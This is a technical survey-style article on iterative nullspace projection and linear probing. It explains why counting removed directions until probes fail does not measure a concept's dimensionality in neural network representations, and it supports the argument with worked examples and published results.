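# Residual linear decodability after successive direction removal as a measure of concept dimensionality

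## Directions, probes and the several meanings of dimension

Residual linear decodability is how well a newly trained linear classifier can still predict a concept from a neural network's internal activity after researchers have deleted one or more directions from that activity. Researchers often find a direction that predicts the concept, delete it, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Some have taken the number of rounds as the number of dimensions the concept occupies inside the network. Whether this is correct depends on the meaning of "dimension", which can refer to at least six different quantities.

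### Activations and linear probes

For a given word or image, each layer of a neural network produces a list of d numbers called the layer's activation, written h. We can treat h as a point (a vector) in a space with d axes, where d is commonly between 128 and 1,024 for the networks in this literature. A direction in this space is a vector w of length one. The dot product h·w, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, gives the position of h along that direction.

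A linear probe tests whether position along some direction predicts a concept. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one layer, labels each input (1 if the text is in French, 0 if not) and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the network unchanged. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on using probes to steer language models, follows the common practice of taking activations at the last token of each text and fitting a logistic regression to yes-or-no labels, with a penalty on large weights. The trained probe computes h·w + b, where h is the activation vector, and predicts the concept when the result is positive. Its weight vector w, rescaled to length one, is the probe's direction, and much of the literature treats it as the concept's direction too.

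A probe for a concept with more than two values uses a matrix of weights, with a row for each value, so it can pick out several directions. The part-of-speech probes in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) span 15 directions in the language model Pythia-410M. A single round of removal can therefore delete more than one dimension, so the number of rounds can be smaller than the number of directions removed.

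A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with chance. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defines chance as the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, which is 50% for two equally common classes but 90% if nine in ten inputs share a label. Others use the accuracy of a uniform guess. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) puts chance at 9.1% for the nesting depth of a bracket sequence, since depth there takes eleven values. The choice matters a good deal when labels are imbalanced. For bracket counts in Python code, Jiang found that overall accuracy and accuracy averaged over the classes differed by as much as 0.55. For a numerical concept, the probe is a regressor and the baseline always predicts the average label.

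### Projecting out a direction, and refitting the probe

Projecting out a direction sets the component of every activation along it to zero. For a unit vector w the formula is

h' = h − (h·w)w.

Taking the dot product of both sides of h' = h − (h·w)w with w gives h'·w = h·w − (h·w)(w·w). Since w·w = 1, h'·w = 0 for every input. The subtraction does not change any component perpendicular to w, and h' is the closest point to h that has no component along w. To remove several directions at once, researchers use mutually perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix U and compute h' = h − UUᵀh.

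Researchers can test the effect of the deletion with a frozen probe or a refitted probe. A frozen probe is trained before the edit and applied unchanged afterwards. If the researcher has deleted that probe's own direction, h'·w is zero for every input, so the probe always outputs the constant b. This follows from the algebra and would happen in any network. A refitted probe is trained from scratch on the edited activations, and its accuracy on held-out examples measures residual decodability.

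The two tests can disagree completely. Jiang trained small networks to track a running quantity, such as the nesting depth of brackets or whether a string has so far contained an odd number of ones, then deleted the probe's direction and fitted a new probe. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for a transformer on the bracket task and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, on the odd-or-even task. Of the 60 trained networks, 58 stayed within 0.02 of their starting accuracy after one deletion.

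*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger language models, for the language in which a text is written. The deleted subspaces came from one collection of mathematics problems and the tests from another. Deletion lowered the accuracy of the frozen probes in most of the models, but new probes could still identify the language. Deleting the same number of random directions left the frozen probes at 100%. This doesn't establish that the chosen subspaces were specific to language, because in three of the models, deleting the directions of greatest overall variance, found without any language labels, also substantially lowered the frozen probes' accuracy. So a frozen probe's failure is weak evidence even about which directions matter.

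### Gender in word vectors

The question of how many directions a concept needs grew out of attempts to remove gender from word vectors, which assign each word a fixed position in space based on the words that appear near it in text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News. They took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and found that one direction explained most of the variance in those differences. They then projected that direction out of words that should be gender-neutral, such as names of occupations. Their method accepts any number k of directions, and they allowed that gender might need more than one, but their data seemed to need only one.

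In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender association remained after the edit. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender association before the edit and sorted their edited vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original association for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the association of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%. The nonlinear result doesn't show whether a linear probe would have done as well, but the clustering result very nearly does. The clustering method assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the border between the clusters is flat, and a linear classifier with at least 92.5% accuracy on those words must exist.

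The next step was to learn the directions from data and remove them repeatedly. *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, Ravfogel and Elazar's account of the method that made this standard, reports results for another set of word vectors. After three hand-picked directions (he minus she, John minus Mary, father minus mother) were removed, a classifier still recovered gender with 98.7% accuracy. Removing one learned direction instead reduced accuracy to 86%, and accuracy reached chance only after 35 removals. Ravfogel and Elazar concluded that gender "is encoded in multiple directions", and the 2020 paper gives the number as "dozens to hundreds".

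If a concept lay along a single direction, deleting that direction should remove it, so if new probes keep succeeding for 35 rounds, the concept seems to fill 35 dimensions. This inference has since spread well beyond word vectors. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) report that the direction in which an object moves "spans tens of approximately orthogonal components" in networks that process video. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe that estimate as the number of perpendicular probes one can train before reaching chance. They accept that the count records what a procedure did, but not that it measures the concept's dimension. They do not dispute the video study's separate evidence from steering, where controlling the motion variable took dozens of dimensions.

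### One label, two copies

A toy case from Jiang shows where the inference fails. The label y is 0 or 1, and the network stores it twice, so h = (y, y). Every activation is therefore (0, 0) or (1, 1).

Suppose the probe reads the first coordinate, w = (1, 0). Then h·w = y, and projecting out w gives

h' = (y, y) − y(1, 0) = (0, y).

The coordinate that the frozen probe uses is now zero for every input. A refitted probe can use the second coordinate to predict y without error. Removing that direction as well maps every activation to (0, 0), where no probe can beat chance. The procedure has removed two directions, so a researcher who trusted the count would call the concept two-dimensional.

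Now project out the diagonal, w = (1, 1)/√2. Here h·w = √2·y, and

h' = (y, y) − √2·y·(1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0).

A single removal has deleted both copies. The network, label and data are the same as before, but choosing a different direction has reduced the count from two to one.

If two coordinates each hold a perfect copy of the label, a probe that penalises large weights weights them equally, so its direction is the diagonal, (1, 1). If the second copy is noisier than the first, the best predictor gives more weight to the first coordinate. Its direction is then no longer the diagonal, and removing it leaves some information about the label. The diagonal is the mean-difference direction, which is defined without a probe as the vector from the average activation of one class to the average activation of the other.

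### Six quantities called dimension

Jin and colleagues distinguish five quantities that researchers tend to conflate. Work on what networks do with their activations adds a sixth, the number of directions the model uses.

| Quantity | What it counts | Why it can differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | The latent variables that determine the label | A network can spread one variable over many coordinates |
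| Sufficient dimension | The fewest linear coordinates that carry all the activations' information about the label | Coordinates outside that set can still correlate with the label |
| Cross-covariance rank | The independent directions along which activations and label vary together on average | It reflects averages only, and misses any other dependence |
| Minimum removal rank | The fewest dimensions a linear edit must remove to meet a stated standard of undecodability | A stricter standard can require a larger edit |
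| Erasure count | The rounds of iterative removal before a stopping rule ends the procedure | It varies with the probe, the data and the rule as well as the concept |
| Directions the model uses | The directions that affect the network's output | A network can ignore information that a probe can read |

Some meanings of dimension have exact definitions. Let X be the activation, a row vector with d entries, and let Y be its label. The sufficient dimension is the smallest r for which some d × r matrix B makes Y independent of X given XB. This means that once the r numbers in XB are known, the rest of the activation adds no information about the label. To define the minimum removal rank, called the guarding rank in some papers, let T be the matrix that performs the edit and I the identity matrix. The rank of I − T is the size of the edit, and the minimum removal rank is the smallest such rank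 among edits that meet the standard for removal.

The definition has to include the standard because "undecodable" can mean, in increasing order of strength, that one particular probe failed, that every linear classifier must fail, or that the edited activations are statistically independent of the label. After the 35 rounds on word vectors, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues measured 49.3% accuracy for a linear classifier, while a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The removal was therefore complete by the linear standard, although the edited vectors were still far from independent of gender.

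For a yes-or-no label the cross-covariance reduces to a single vector. If a fraction p of the inputs has the label 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes, then

Cov(h, y) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

which points along the mean-difference direction. Its rank is therefore one, or zero if the two averages coincide, however the classes are scattered around them.

In the two-copy example, the first four quantities in the table all equal one, while the erasure count is one or two depending on the probe. The four agree only because the example is simple. An angle, such as the heading of a moving ball, is one latent variable, but a network that represents it by its sine and cosine needs two linear coordinates. The quantities also differ when a label records whether two independent variables, each symmetric around zero, have the same sign. Two latent variables generate that label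 and both coordinates are necessary to recover it, but the class averages are equal, so the cross-covariance is zero. A least-squares probe therefore gives no direction to remove, and the erasure count is also zero.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues labelled words as male-biased, female-biased or neutral by the position of their vectors along the he-minus-she direction. If the probe reads the same vectors that supplied those scores, that one coordinate determines the label, so the sufficient dimension is one by construction. A classifier still reached 98.7% accuracy after the three hand-picked removals, which included this direction. The other directions added no information about the label beyond that coordinate, but they correlated with it, so a refitted probe could still use them to predict the label. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection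 along a difference of averages gave protection comparable to that of the 35 rounds of removal, so blocking linear classifiers did not require removing 35 dimensions.

The first five quantities don't establish what the network does with the information. In the two-copy example, later layers might use the first coordinate, the second or neither, and the probe results would be the same. Jiang's experiments include a trained network that didn't need the decodable directions, though it was an exception among the networks tested. In this Mamba model, on the odd-or-even task, removing 23 directions lowered a refitted probe's score to 0.514 (chance is 0.5) without reducing the model's accuracy on the task. Even when a network does respond to a concept, the best direction for decoding it may not be the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions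 from a continuous family while holding the side effects of steering fixed. At the main layer, the best directions for probing and steering differed in all six combinations of model and concept.

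## The iterative procedure and the counts it has produced

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the delete-and-refit test and counts the deleted directions. Ravfogel and colleagues designed it to hide an attribute such as gender from linear classifiers, and deleting more directions than necessary does little harm for that purpose. But when INLP is used to measure dimension, unnecessary deletions make the count too high.

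### The algorithm

Let Pᵢ be the matrix that carries out all the deletions of the first i rounds. At the start P₀ = I, the identity matrix, which leaves every activation as it is. Each round then has these steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the edited activations Pᵢ₋₁h. Its weights form a matrix Wᵢ with d columns. If the label has two values, the matrix has a single row.
2. Find the nullspace of Wᵢ, the set of all vectors x with Wᵢx = 0. The classifier gives the same output for every activation in this set. The matrix Nᵢ = I − Wᵢᵀ(WᵢWᵢᵀ)⁻¹Wᵢ moves an activation to the nearest point in the nullspace.
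3. Combine the new deletion with the old ones: Pᵢ = NᵢPᵢ₋₁.
4. Return to step 1, or stop and keep Pᵢ.

If Wᵢ is a single row w of length one, Nᵢ reduces to I − wwᵀ, which projects out one direction. The inverse in step 2 exists only if the rows of Wᵢ are linearly independent. If they aren't, one can replace them with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. The procedure also works for numerical labels, with a regressor in place of the classifier.

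When projections are multiplied together, a later one can put back part of what an earlier one removed if the deleted directions aren't perpendicular. In INLP they are perpendicular, because the probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. Once w₁ is gone from the data, adding a multiple of w₁ to the next weight vector makes the vector longer without changing its predictions, so the penalised probe has no w₁ component. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the combined matrix is itself a projection, onto the vectors that have no effect on any classifier so far. With a two-valued label, n rounds remove at most n dimensions.

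Over many rounds, rounding errors build up in the product. The procedure therefore stores the matrix Rᵢ = I − Nᵢ, which projects onto the directions deleted in round i, and takes the nullspace of the sum R₁ + … + Rₙ. This gives the same set of vectors, because for any x, xᵀ(R₁ + … + Rₙ)x is the sum of the squared lengths of x's components along the deleted directions, which is zero only if every component is zero.

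Step 4 needs a stopping rule, and the 2020 paper describes two. In the text, the loop continues until no classifier can be trained, but the formal algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input, which was 35 for the word vectors. The best-known count in this literature was therefore an input to the algorithm, though accuracy had reached chance by the end of the 35 rounds.

### When one round removes several dimensions

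When a label has several values, a round of INLP deletes all the directions that the classifier's rows span. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this version on BERT-base, a language model trained to predict masked words, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They tested whether the model's word predictions get worse when a grammatical property is no longer linearly readable. They stopped removing directions when a newly trained classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common class.

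The procedure removed 264 directions in 22 rounds for the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags, and 585 directions in 13 rounds for the 45 fine-grained tags. Each round removes one direction per class. Measured by directions, the finer label looks more than twice as large as the coarser one, but measured by rounds it looks smaller. Much of the difference between 264 and 585 comes from the number of rows in the classifier, which the researcher fixed by choosing a tag set.

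The totals can also exceed the number of dimensions in the space. When Elazar and colleagues ran BERT with the target words hidden, as in its training, they listed 820 directions for the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, but the space has only 768 dimensions. The 820 must be a count of classifier rows, 41 in each of 20 rounds, and little or nothing can have been left to remove by the end. BERT's word-prediction accuracy fell from 56.98% to 4.67%. Removing the same number of random directions also gave 4.67%, as expected if both removals had erased the entire activation.

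For the start of a phrase, the table lists 35 directions and two classes, which would mean 17.5 rounds if each round removed one direction per class. A two-valued classifier needs only one row, so there were probably 35 rounds that removed one direction each. For word vectors, the number of rounds is 35, but the number of directions is unclear because Ravfogel and Elazar describe "35 orthogonal directions" while using a classifier that separated three classes. With one row per class, the 35 rounds could have removed up to 105 of the 300 dimensions.

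Jin and colleagues avoid this confusion by recording the number of rounds separately from the rank of I − Pᵢ. The two are equal only if each round removes exactly one new direction.

### How a removal count became a dimension

Ravfogel and colleagues aimed for "linear guarding", which requires every linear classifier to fail. The experiment shows only that the trained classifiers failed. A smaller edit might also meet the goal or produce the same result.

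In one passage, the authors cautiously describe the later directions as correlating with the labels and predicting them to some degree. But their "dozens to hundreds" is a claim about the concept, and it needs more support than the procedure gives. Deleting n perpendicular directions always removes n dimensions, whatever the concept is like. To conclude that the concept itself needs n dimensions, one would have to rule out a smaller edit that works just as well. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* found such an edit for the gender data, using a single projection.

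The "hundreds" probably come from an experiment on short biographies, where the label was the person's gender and the network's task was to name the profession. Ravfogel and colleagues again set the number of classifiers themselves, using 100 when they represented a biography by its word counts, 150 for summed word vectors and 300 for BERT. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues specify in *nullspace projection*, the page for their code, that the 300-round projection applies to layer 12 of BERT-base. A linear classifier may fail to predict gender across the whole dataset but still succeed among, say, the nurses, so they trained each round's classifier on one profession chosen at random from 28. The 300 rounds therefore combine classifiers for gender within different professions, and it would be surprising if the same direction predicted gender in all of them.

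Later work took the count more literally as a measure of dimensionality. Elazar and colleagues interpreted each probe as identifying a unique direction that corresponds to the property. By 2026, Joseph and colleagues were treating the count as the "effective dimensionality" of a physical variable. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) ran a similar loop and described it in terms of intrinsic dimensionality. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) used the loop to argue that the information behind the choice between "a" and "an" occupies one dimension.

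Low counts constrain the minimum removal rank more tightly than high counts do. If linear probes fail after a researcher removes m dimensions, the minimum removal rank, by that standard of failure, is at most m. A count of one therefore leaves very little uncertainty, since the only smaller edit is no edit. A count of 35 allows any rank from 1 to 35, or from 1 to 105 if each round removed three dimensions.

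### Reading a curve of residual decodability

The final count omits most of what the procedure measures. A plot of each refitted probe's held-out score against the number of dimensions removed, with a line for chance, gives a fuller record. The plot should also show a control that removes random subspaces, because removing enough dimensions from any space will eventually make every probe fail.

For the word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy has been published at four points in the procedure: 100% before any removal, 86% after the first learned direction was removed, 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. The last 25 rounds, which make up most of the count, lowered accuracy by only five percentage points. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead left accuracy at 80.7%, 26 points higher than after ten learned rounds, so the choice of directions matters at least as much as the number.

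A sudden drop to chance suggests that the deleted directions contained everything a linear probe could use. The a/an study is the clearest case, with accuracy above 99.8% before the deletion and no better than chance after it. The drop can also come late, as in the two-copy example when the probe uses one coordinate at a time. A probe that uses the diagonal drops to chance immediately, so the length of the flat stretch before the drop depends partly on the probe.

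A long plateau near the starting score suggests redundancy, meaning that the remaining directions can replace the deleted ones almost perfectly. A lower plateau needs to be compared with the baseline before anyone interprets it. In the named-entity data that Elazar and colleagues used, always guessing the most common class gives 86.09% accuracy. A curve that levels off at 86% on that data is therefore at the baseline, though it may look as if much of the information has survived.

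A slow decline invites the reading that the concept is spread over many dimensions, each holding a little of it. That reading can be wrong even when every coordinate does hold a little. Suppose that sixteen coordinates each equal 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the classes are equally common. With m coordinates left, the best linear probe adds them up and has accuracy

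Φ(0.5√m),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. All sixteen together give 97.7%. If a researcher deletes them one by one, the best probe still scores 92.1% after eight deletions, 84.1% after twelve and 69.1% after fifteen, and it reaches 50% only after the sixteenth. But the classes differ along just one direction, the diagonal on which all sixteen coordinates are equal. Deleting that direction takes accuracy from 97.7% to 50% in one step. The gradual curve shows how the researcher went about the deletion, and the minimum removal rank is one throughout.

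Some curves rise again after a removal. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, the scores of successive probes for direction of motion form a sawtooth, while those for speed do not. Joseph and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the model stores direction in pairs of features resembling a sine and a cosine. However, a deletion cannot improve the best possible linear probe. Since P is symmetric, w·(Ph) = (Pw)·h, so any probe on the edited activations gives the same outputs as some probe on the unedited ones. If the score rises, either the earlier probe had not found the best fit or the later one did better on the held-out sample by chance. Each round also deletes the sine and cosine directions together, so pairing alone doesn't explain why the next probe should do better. The sawtooth may still reflect something about how the model represents direction, but only through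 the way the probes were trained.

### The published counts

Joseph and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the representation of hidden parts of a clip, and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing the missing pixels. Their motion data are 392 synthetic clips of a single sphere, covering every combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. The direction probe has two outputs, the sine and cosine of the angle, so K rounds remove up to 2K dimensions, and Joseph and colleagues report 2K. They report K for the speed probe and for the plausibility probe, which separates possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, because each of these probes has one output.

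The stopping rules for direction and speed use R², the share of the variation in the label that a probe accounts for, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. Alongside the main plot of dimensionality, the authors give thresholds of R² below 0.3 for direction, R² below 0.1 for speed and accuracy below 55% for plausibility. Their description of the method gives lower R² thresholds, 0.1 for direction and 0.05 for speed. It also allows the sequence to end on a large error alone, such as an average error above 80° for direction, where guessing gives about 90°.

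| Study | Model and layer | Label | Stopping rule | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | GloVe word vectors, 300 dimensions | Gender association of a word | 35 rounds set | 35 rounds, final accuracy 49.3% |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | BERT-base, layer 12 | Gender of a biography's subject | 300 rounds set | 300 rounds |
| Elazar and colleagues | BERT-base, words visible | Six grammatical and named-entity labels | Within one point of the most common class | 22 to 738 directions |
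| Joseph and colleagues, main text | About one-third of the way through the model | Direction of motion | R² below 0.3 | 40 to 50 |
| Joseph and colleagues, main text | About one-third of the way through the model | Physical plausibility | Accuracy below 55% | About 20 |
| Joseph and colleagues, appendix | V-JEPA 2 Large, layer 8 | Direction, speed, plausibility | R² below 0.1, R² below 0.05, accuracy below 55%, or an alternative error limit | 136, 28 and 15 dimensions |
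| Alam | VideoMAE-base, layer 5 | Physical plausibility | "Near chance", no figure given | 2 to 3 rounds |
| Kim and Lee | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 1B, token embeddings | Whether a word starts with a vowel sound | Cross-validated accuracy below 60% | 1 direction |

The video counts vary a good deal from one layer to the next. For direction, the appendix lists 14 dimensions at layer 2 and 114 at layer 3, then 122, 66 and 120 at layers 9, 10 and 11. The model seems unlikely to compress direction to half its size at layer 10 and expand it again one layer later. The count is exactly 400 at each of the last four layers, 20 to 23, which looks more like a cap on the number of rounds than four separate probe failures. It also conflicts with the main text's figure of up to about 80 features for direction near the output.

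At the other extreme, plausibility has a dimension of 1 at each of the first five layers. Joseph and colleagues found that linear probes for plausibility are close to chance until about a third of the way through the network, so the count in those layers is low because there was hardly anything to decode. In the a/an study, a count of 1 follows an almost perfect first probe. Because the same count can arise in such different ways, it can't be interpreted without the score at round zero.

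Comparisons between variables also depend on the unit of counting. At layer 8, direction appears almost five times as large as speed, with 136 dimensions against 28. Counted in rounds, the figures are 68 and 28, because direction is an angle predicted with two outputs, so each round removes two dimensions. Counting both is reasonable if the goal is to count deleted dimensions, but the reported numbers are then not counts of how many times each concept survived removal.

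### Which differences could come from the stopping rules alone

The word-vector count is very sensitive to the stopping rule. Stopping at the first score below 55% would have ended the procedure by round ten, when accuracy was 54.4%. The same data would then have given a count of ten or fewer, making the claim of "dozens to hundreds" harder to justify.

Baselines have a similar effect in BERT. With the words visible, the named-entity probe started at 93.53%, with a floor of 86.09%, and could fall about six and a half points before the rule ended the procedure. The probe for fine-grained part of speech started at 89.50%, with a floor of 13.22%, and could fall about 75 points. The procedure took 7 rounds for named entities and 13 for fine-grained tags. The difference may partly reflect how BERT represents the two properties, but the named-entity probe also started much closer to its stopping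 point.

The threshold alone can't explain why Joseph and colleagues report different counts for direction of motion. Their appendix gives 136 dimensions and their main text gives 40 to 50, a gap that could arise because a rule of R² below 0.1 lets the loop run longer than a rule of 0.3. But in a steering experiment at layer 8 of the same model, they used the appendix's threshold of 0.1, trained probes on 240 clips, and got only 25 probes, or 50 dimensions. Something else must have changed, perhaps the training sample. The appendix also describes the direction subspace in another way, as a stack of weights from probes at each position in the frame, which could produce a larger number. Agreeing on a threshold would still not fix the count, because Jin and colleagues reproduced the video protocol and found that its count changes with the coordinates used for the activations.

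The two plausibility counts are further apart, at about 20 for Joseph and colleagues and 2 to 3 for Alam. Alam used a smaller model, VideoMAE-base, with 216 training videos, and reduced the 768 coordinates to 64 before fitting each steering probe. The first probe reached only 70.1%, whereas the V-JEPA 2 probes reached roughly 85 to 95%. Alam's accuracy therefore had to fall only 15 points to reach 55%, compared with 30 to 40 points for the others. Alam also gives no threshold for stopping. Later probes at 57% could be described as near chance, but a 55% threshold would require further iterations. The different stopping rules could explain part of the gap, and the differences in model and starting accuracy could explain the rest. Alam suggests that the low count helps explain why adding a single vector can change the model's plausibility judgments. The steering result doesn't depend on that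 argument, and the count is too loosely defined to add much support.

The a/an result depends least on the choice of rule. Kim and Lee worked with token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a language model looks up for each word or word piece before its first layer. They trained probes on about 9,000 to 10,000 tokens for which spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested them on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The first direction correctly classified all 41 exceptions for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. Kim and Lee allowed up to 20 further directions, but after they deleted the first, the new probes' cross-validated accuracy was 40.82%, 38.31% and 51.74%, all below the 60% limit.

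These scores need their own baseline, because consonant-initial tokens outnumber vowel-initial ones by about four to one and the refitted probe gave the two classes equal weight. Kim and Lee shuffled the labels 200 times and found average accuracies of 61.2%, 59.4% and 56.9%. The real scores were lower than every shuffled one. It is odd for probes to do reliably worse than chance. This may be because they fitted the first direction to all the training tokens, including those that cross-validation later holds out. If deleting that direction evens out the class averages over the whole set, any difference that remains in four-fifths of the tokens must run the opposite way in the other fifth, so a probe trained on the larger part will tend to misclassify the smaller. In a separate check that doesn't depend on those folds, a small nonlinear network tested on the exceptions after the deletion had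 class-balanced accuracies of 0.542, 0.542 and 0.486, where chance is 0.5.

The 60% limit was poorly matched to these baselines. For Llama it was below the average for shuffled labels, so a probe with no information would usually have passed and the loop would have continued. A limit that is too low can inflate a count, but it can't produce a count of one.

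## Why removing a classifier's direction leaves the concept readable

The direction that best predicts a concept is usually different from the direction whose removal stops linear probes from predicting it. INLP removes the direction that predicts best, so refitted probes can stay above chance round after round, even with unlimited data and a concept whose sufficient dimension is one.

### Where a well-fitted probe points

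Write δ = μ₁ − μ₀ for the mean difference and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. A least-squares probe minimises the average squared error of its predictions. If Σ has an inverse, the probe's weights are

w = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y) = p(1 − p)Σ⁻¹δ,

so the probe points along the inverse covariance times the mean difference.

The inverse covariance lowers the weight on noisy coordinates. It also gives weight to coordinates that carry no information about the label on their own but share noise with one that does. If one coordinate holds the concept plus some noise, and another holds only the same noise, subtracting the second from the first leaves only the concept.

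Projecting out w changes the mean difference to

δ' = δ − (δ·w)w/(w·w),

which is zero only if δ and w are parallel. They are parallel when the activations' position along δ is uncorrelated with their position along every perpendicular direction. The sixteen equally noisy coordinates of the earlier example meet this condition, so one deletion was enough there. Otherwise some of the mean difference survives, and a refitted least-squares probe must do better than a constant guess.

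Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) proved in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that, for numerical labels, removing the direction of covariance between the representations and the labels makes every linear regressor useless in one step. The first round of INLP instead removes the best regressor's direction, which is generally different. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that INLP "may remove an unnecessarily large number of dimensions".

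Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, break the probe down by principal directions, the perpendicular axes along which the activations' coordinates are uncorrelated with one another. The weight on each axis is

c / (v + λ/n),

where c is the covariance between the position along that axis and the target, v is the variance along the axis, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. With no penalty, an axis with a hundredth of the variance gets a hundred times the weight for the same covariance. As λ grows, the variances matter less and the weights become proportional to c. For a yes-or-no label, a heavily penalised probe therefore points close to the mean difference.

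Emneby and colleagues found that unpenalised probes tend towards low-variance directions. They predicted people's birth years from the 4,096-dimensional activations of the language model Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts. The variance was 0.021 along the unpenalised probe's direction and 3.83 along a penalised probe's. Some of this difference was due to overfitting, because on a separate split the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the penalised probe's error barely changed.

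In the other case, a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, a single principal direction with almost no variance (about 10⁻¹⁸) held 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Overfitting can't explain this, because the data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols and so had no sampling error.

### A one-dimensional concept that survives deletion

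Jin and colleagues use an example small enough to work by hand. Let S and N be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of S, +1 or −1, and the activation has two coordinates:

X = (S + aN, N).

S is the concept, N is noise, and a sets how much of the noise gets into the first coordinate. Take a = 1, so X = (S + N, N). The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The covariance of X with the label is (c, 0), where c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 is the average absolute value of S. Multiplying the inverse by (c, 0) gives a fitted direction of (1, −1), and

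X·(1, −1) = S + N − N = S.

The probe recovers S exactly, so its accuracy is 100%. It gives the second coordinate as much weight as the first, although the second coordinate is independent of the label.

Now delete (1, −1). The only perpendicular direction is (1, 1), and the position along it is proportional to

X·(1, 1) = S + 2N.

This has variance 1 + 4 = 5 and covariance c with the label, so a refitted probe reaches

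R² = c²/5 = (2/π)/5 ≈ 0.127.

The sign of S + bN matches the sign of S with probability ½ + arctan(1/b)/π, so the accuracy for b = 2 is 64.8%, well above chance. Before the deletion, R² was 2/π ≈ 0.637, the highest value a linear predictor can reach on this label.

Deleting (1, 0) instead leaves (0, N), which is independent of the label, so no probe can beat chance. The direction (1, 0) is the mean-difference direction, because N averages zero in both classes. As a classifier, it gives X·(1, 0) = S + N, which predicts the label only 75% of the time, whereas the direction whose deletion leaves the concept partly readable is 100% accurate.

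A penalty on large weights moves the probe from one of these directions towards the other. If the penalty adds λ to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, the fitted direction becomes (1 + λ, −1), with these results:

| Direction deleted | Its own accuracy | What remains | Refitted accuracy | Refitted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), no penalty | 100% | S + 2N | 64.8% | 0.127 |
| (2, −1), λ = 1 | 85.2% | S + 3N | 60.2% | 0.064 |
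| (11, −1), λ = 10 | 76.5% | S + 12N | 52.6% | 0.004 |
| (1, 0), mean difference | 75.0% | N | 50.0% | 0 |

In this example, the worse a direction is at predicting the label, the more its deletion removes.

A fall from 100% to 65% might still suggest that most of the concept went with the first direction. It need not fall nearly so far. Shrink the noise to a tenth of its size, so that

X = (S + 0.1N, 0.1N).

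The covariance matrix now has rows (1.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 101). The fitted direction is again (1, −1), which again recovers S exactly. What remains is proportional to

X·(1, 1) = S + 0.2N.

A refitted probe has an accuracy of ½ + arctan(5)/π = 93.7%, and R² falls only from 0.637 to (2/π)/1.04 ≈ 0.612. S is still the only variable that matters, and deleting (1, 0) would remove the concept in one step, but a researcher who saw accuracy stay near 94% might infer that the network stores the concept at least twice.

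In both examples the probe is at 45° to the mean difference, so deleting its direction leaves 71% of the mean difference's length. The refitted accuracies differ because the second example has much less noise. Predicting residual decodability therefore requires knowing the noise along the remaining directions as well as the angle between the probe and the mean difference. With noise of 0.01N in each coordinate, accuracy after the deletion would be 99.4%, so the very small losses that Jiang measured after one deletion do not by themselves show that his networks held a second copy.

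### Reading a concept and changing it

Separating the two variables makes the geometry clearer:

X = S(1, 0) + N(a, 1).

Changing S moves the activation along (1, 0), and changing N moves it along (a, 1). To predict S without interference from N, the probe's output must stay the same when the activation moves along (a, 1), so the probe's direction must be perpendicular to (a, 1), which gives (1, −a). Deleting (1, −a) leaves only the line along (a, 1). Unless a = 0, that line isn't perpendicular to (1, 0), so changing S still moves the activation along it.

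Other work on probing makes the same distinction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes the direction that separates two classes from the direction in which an activation must move for the model to treat a feature as having the opposite value. For image models, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives each concept a decoding direction, which detects the concept in part of an image, and an encoding direction, which is used to study how the network's prediction changes with the concept's presence.

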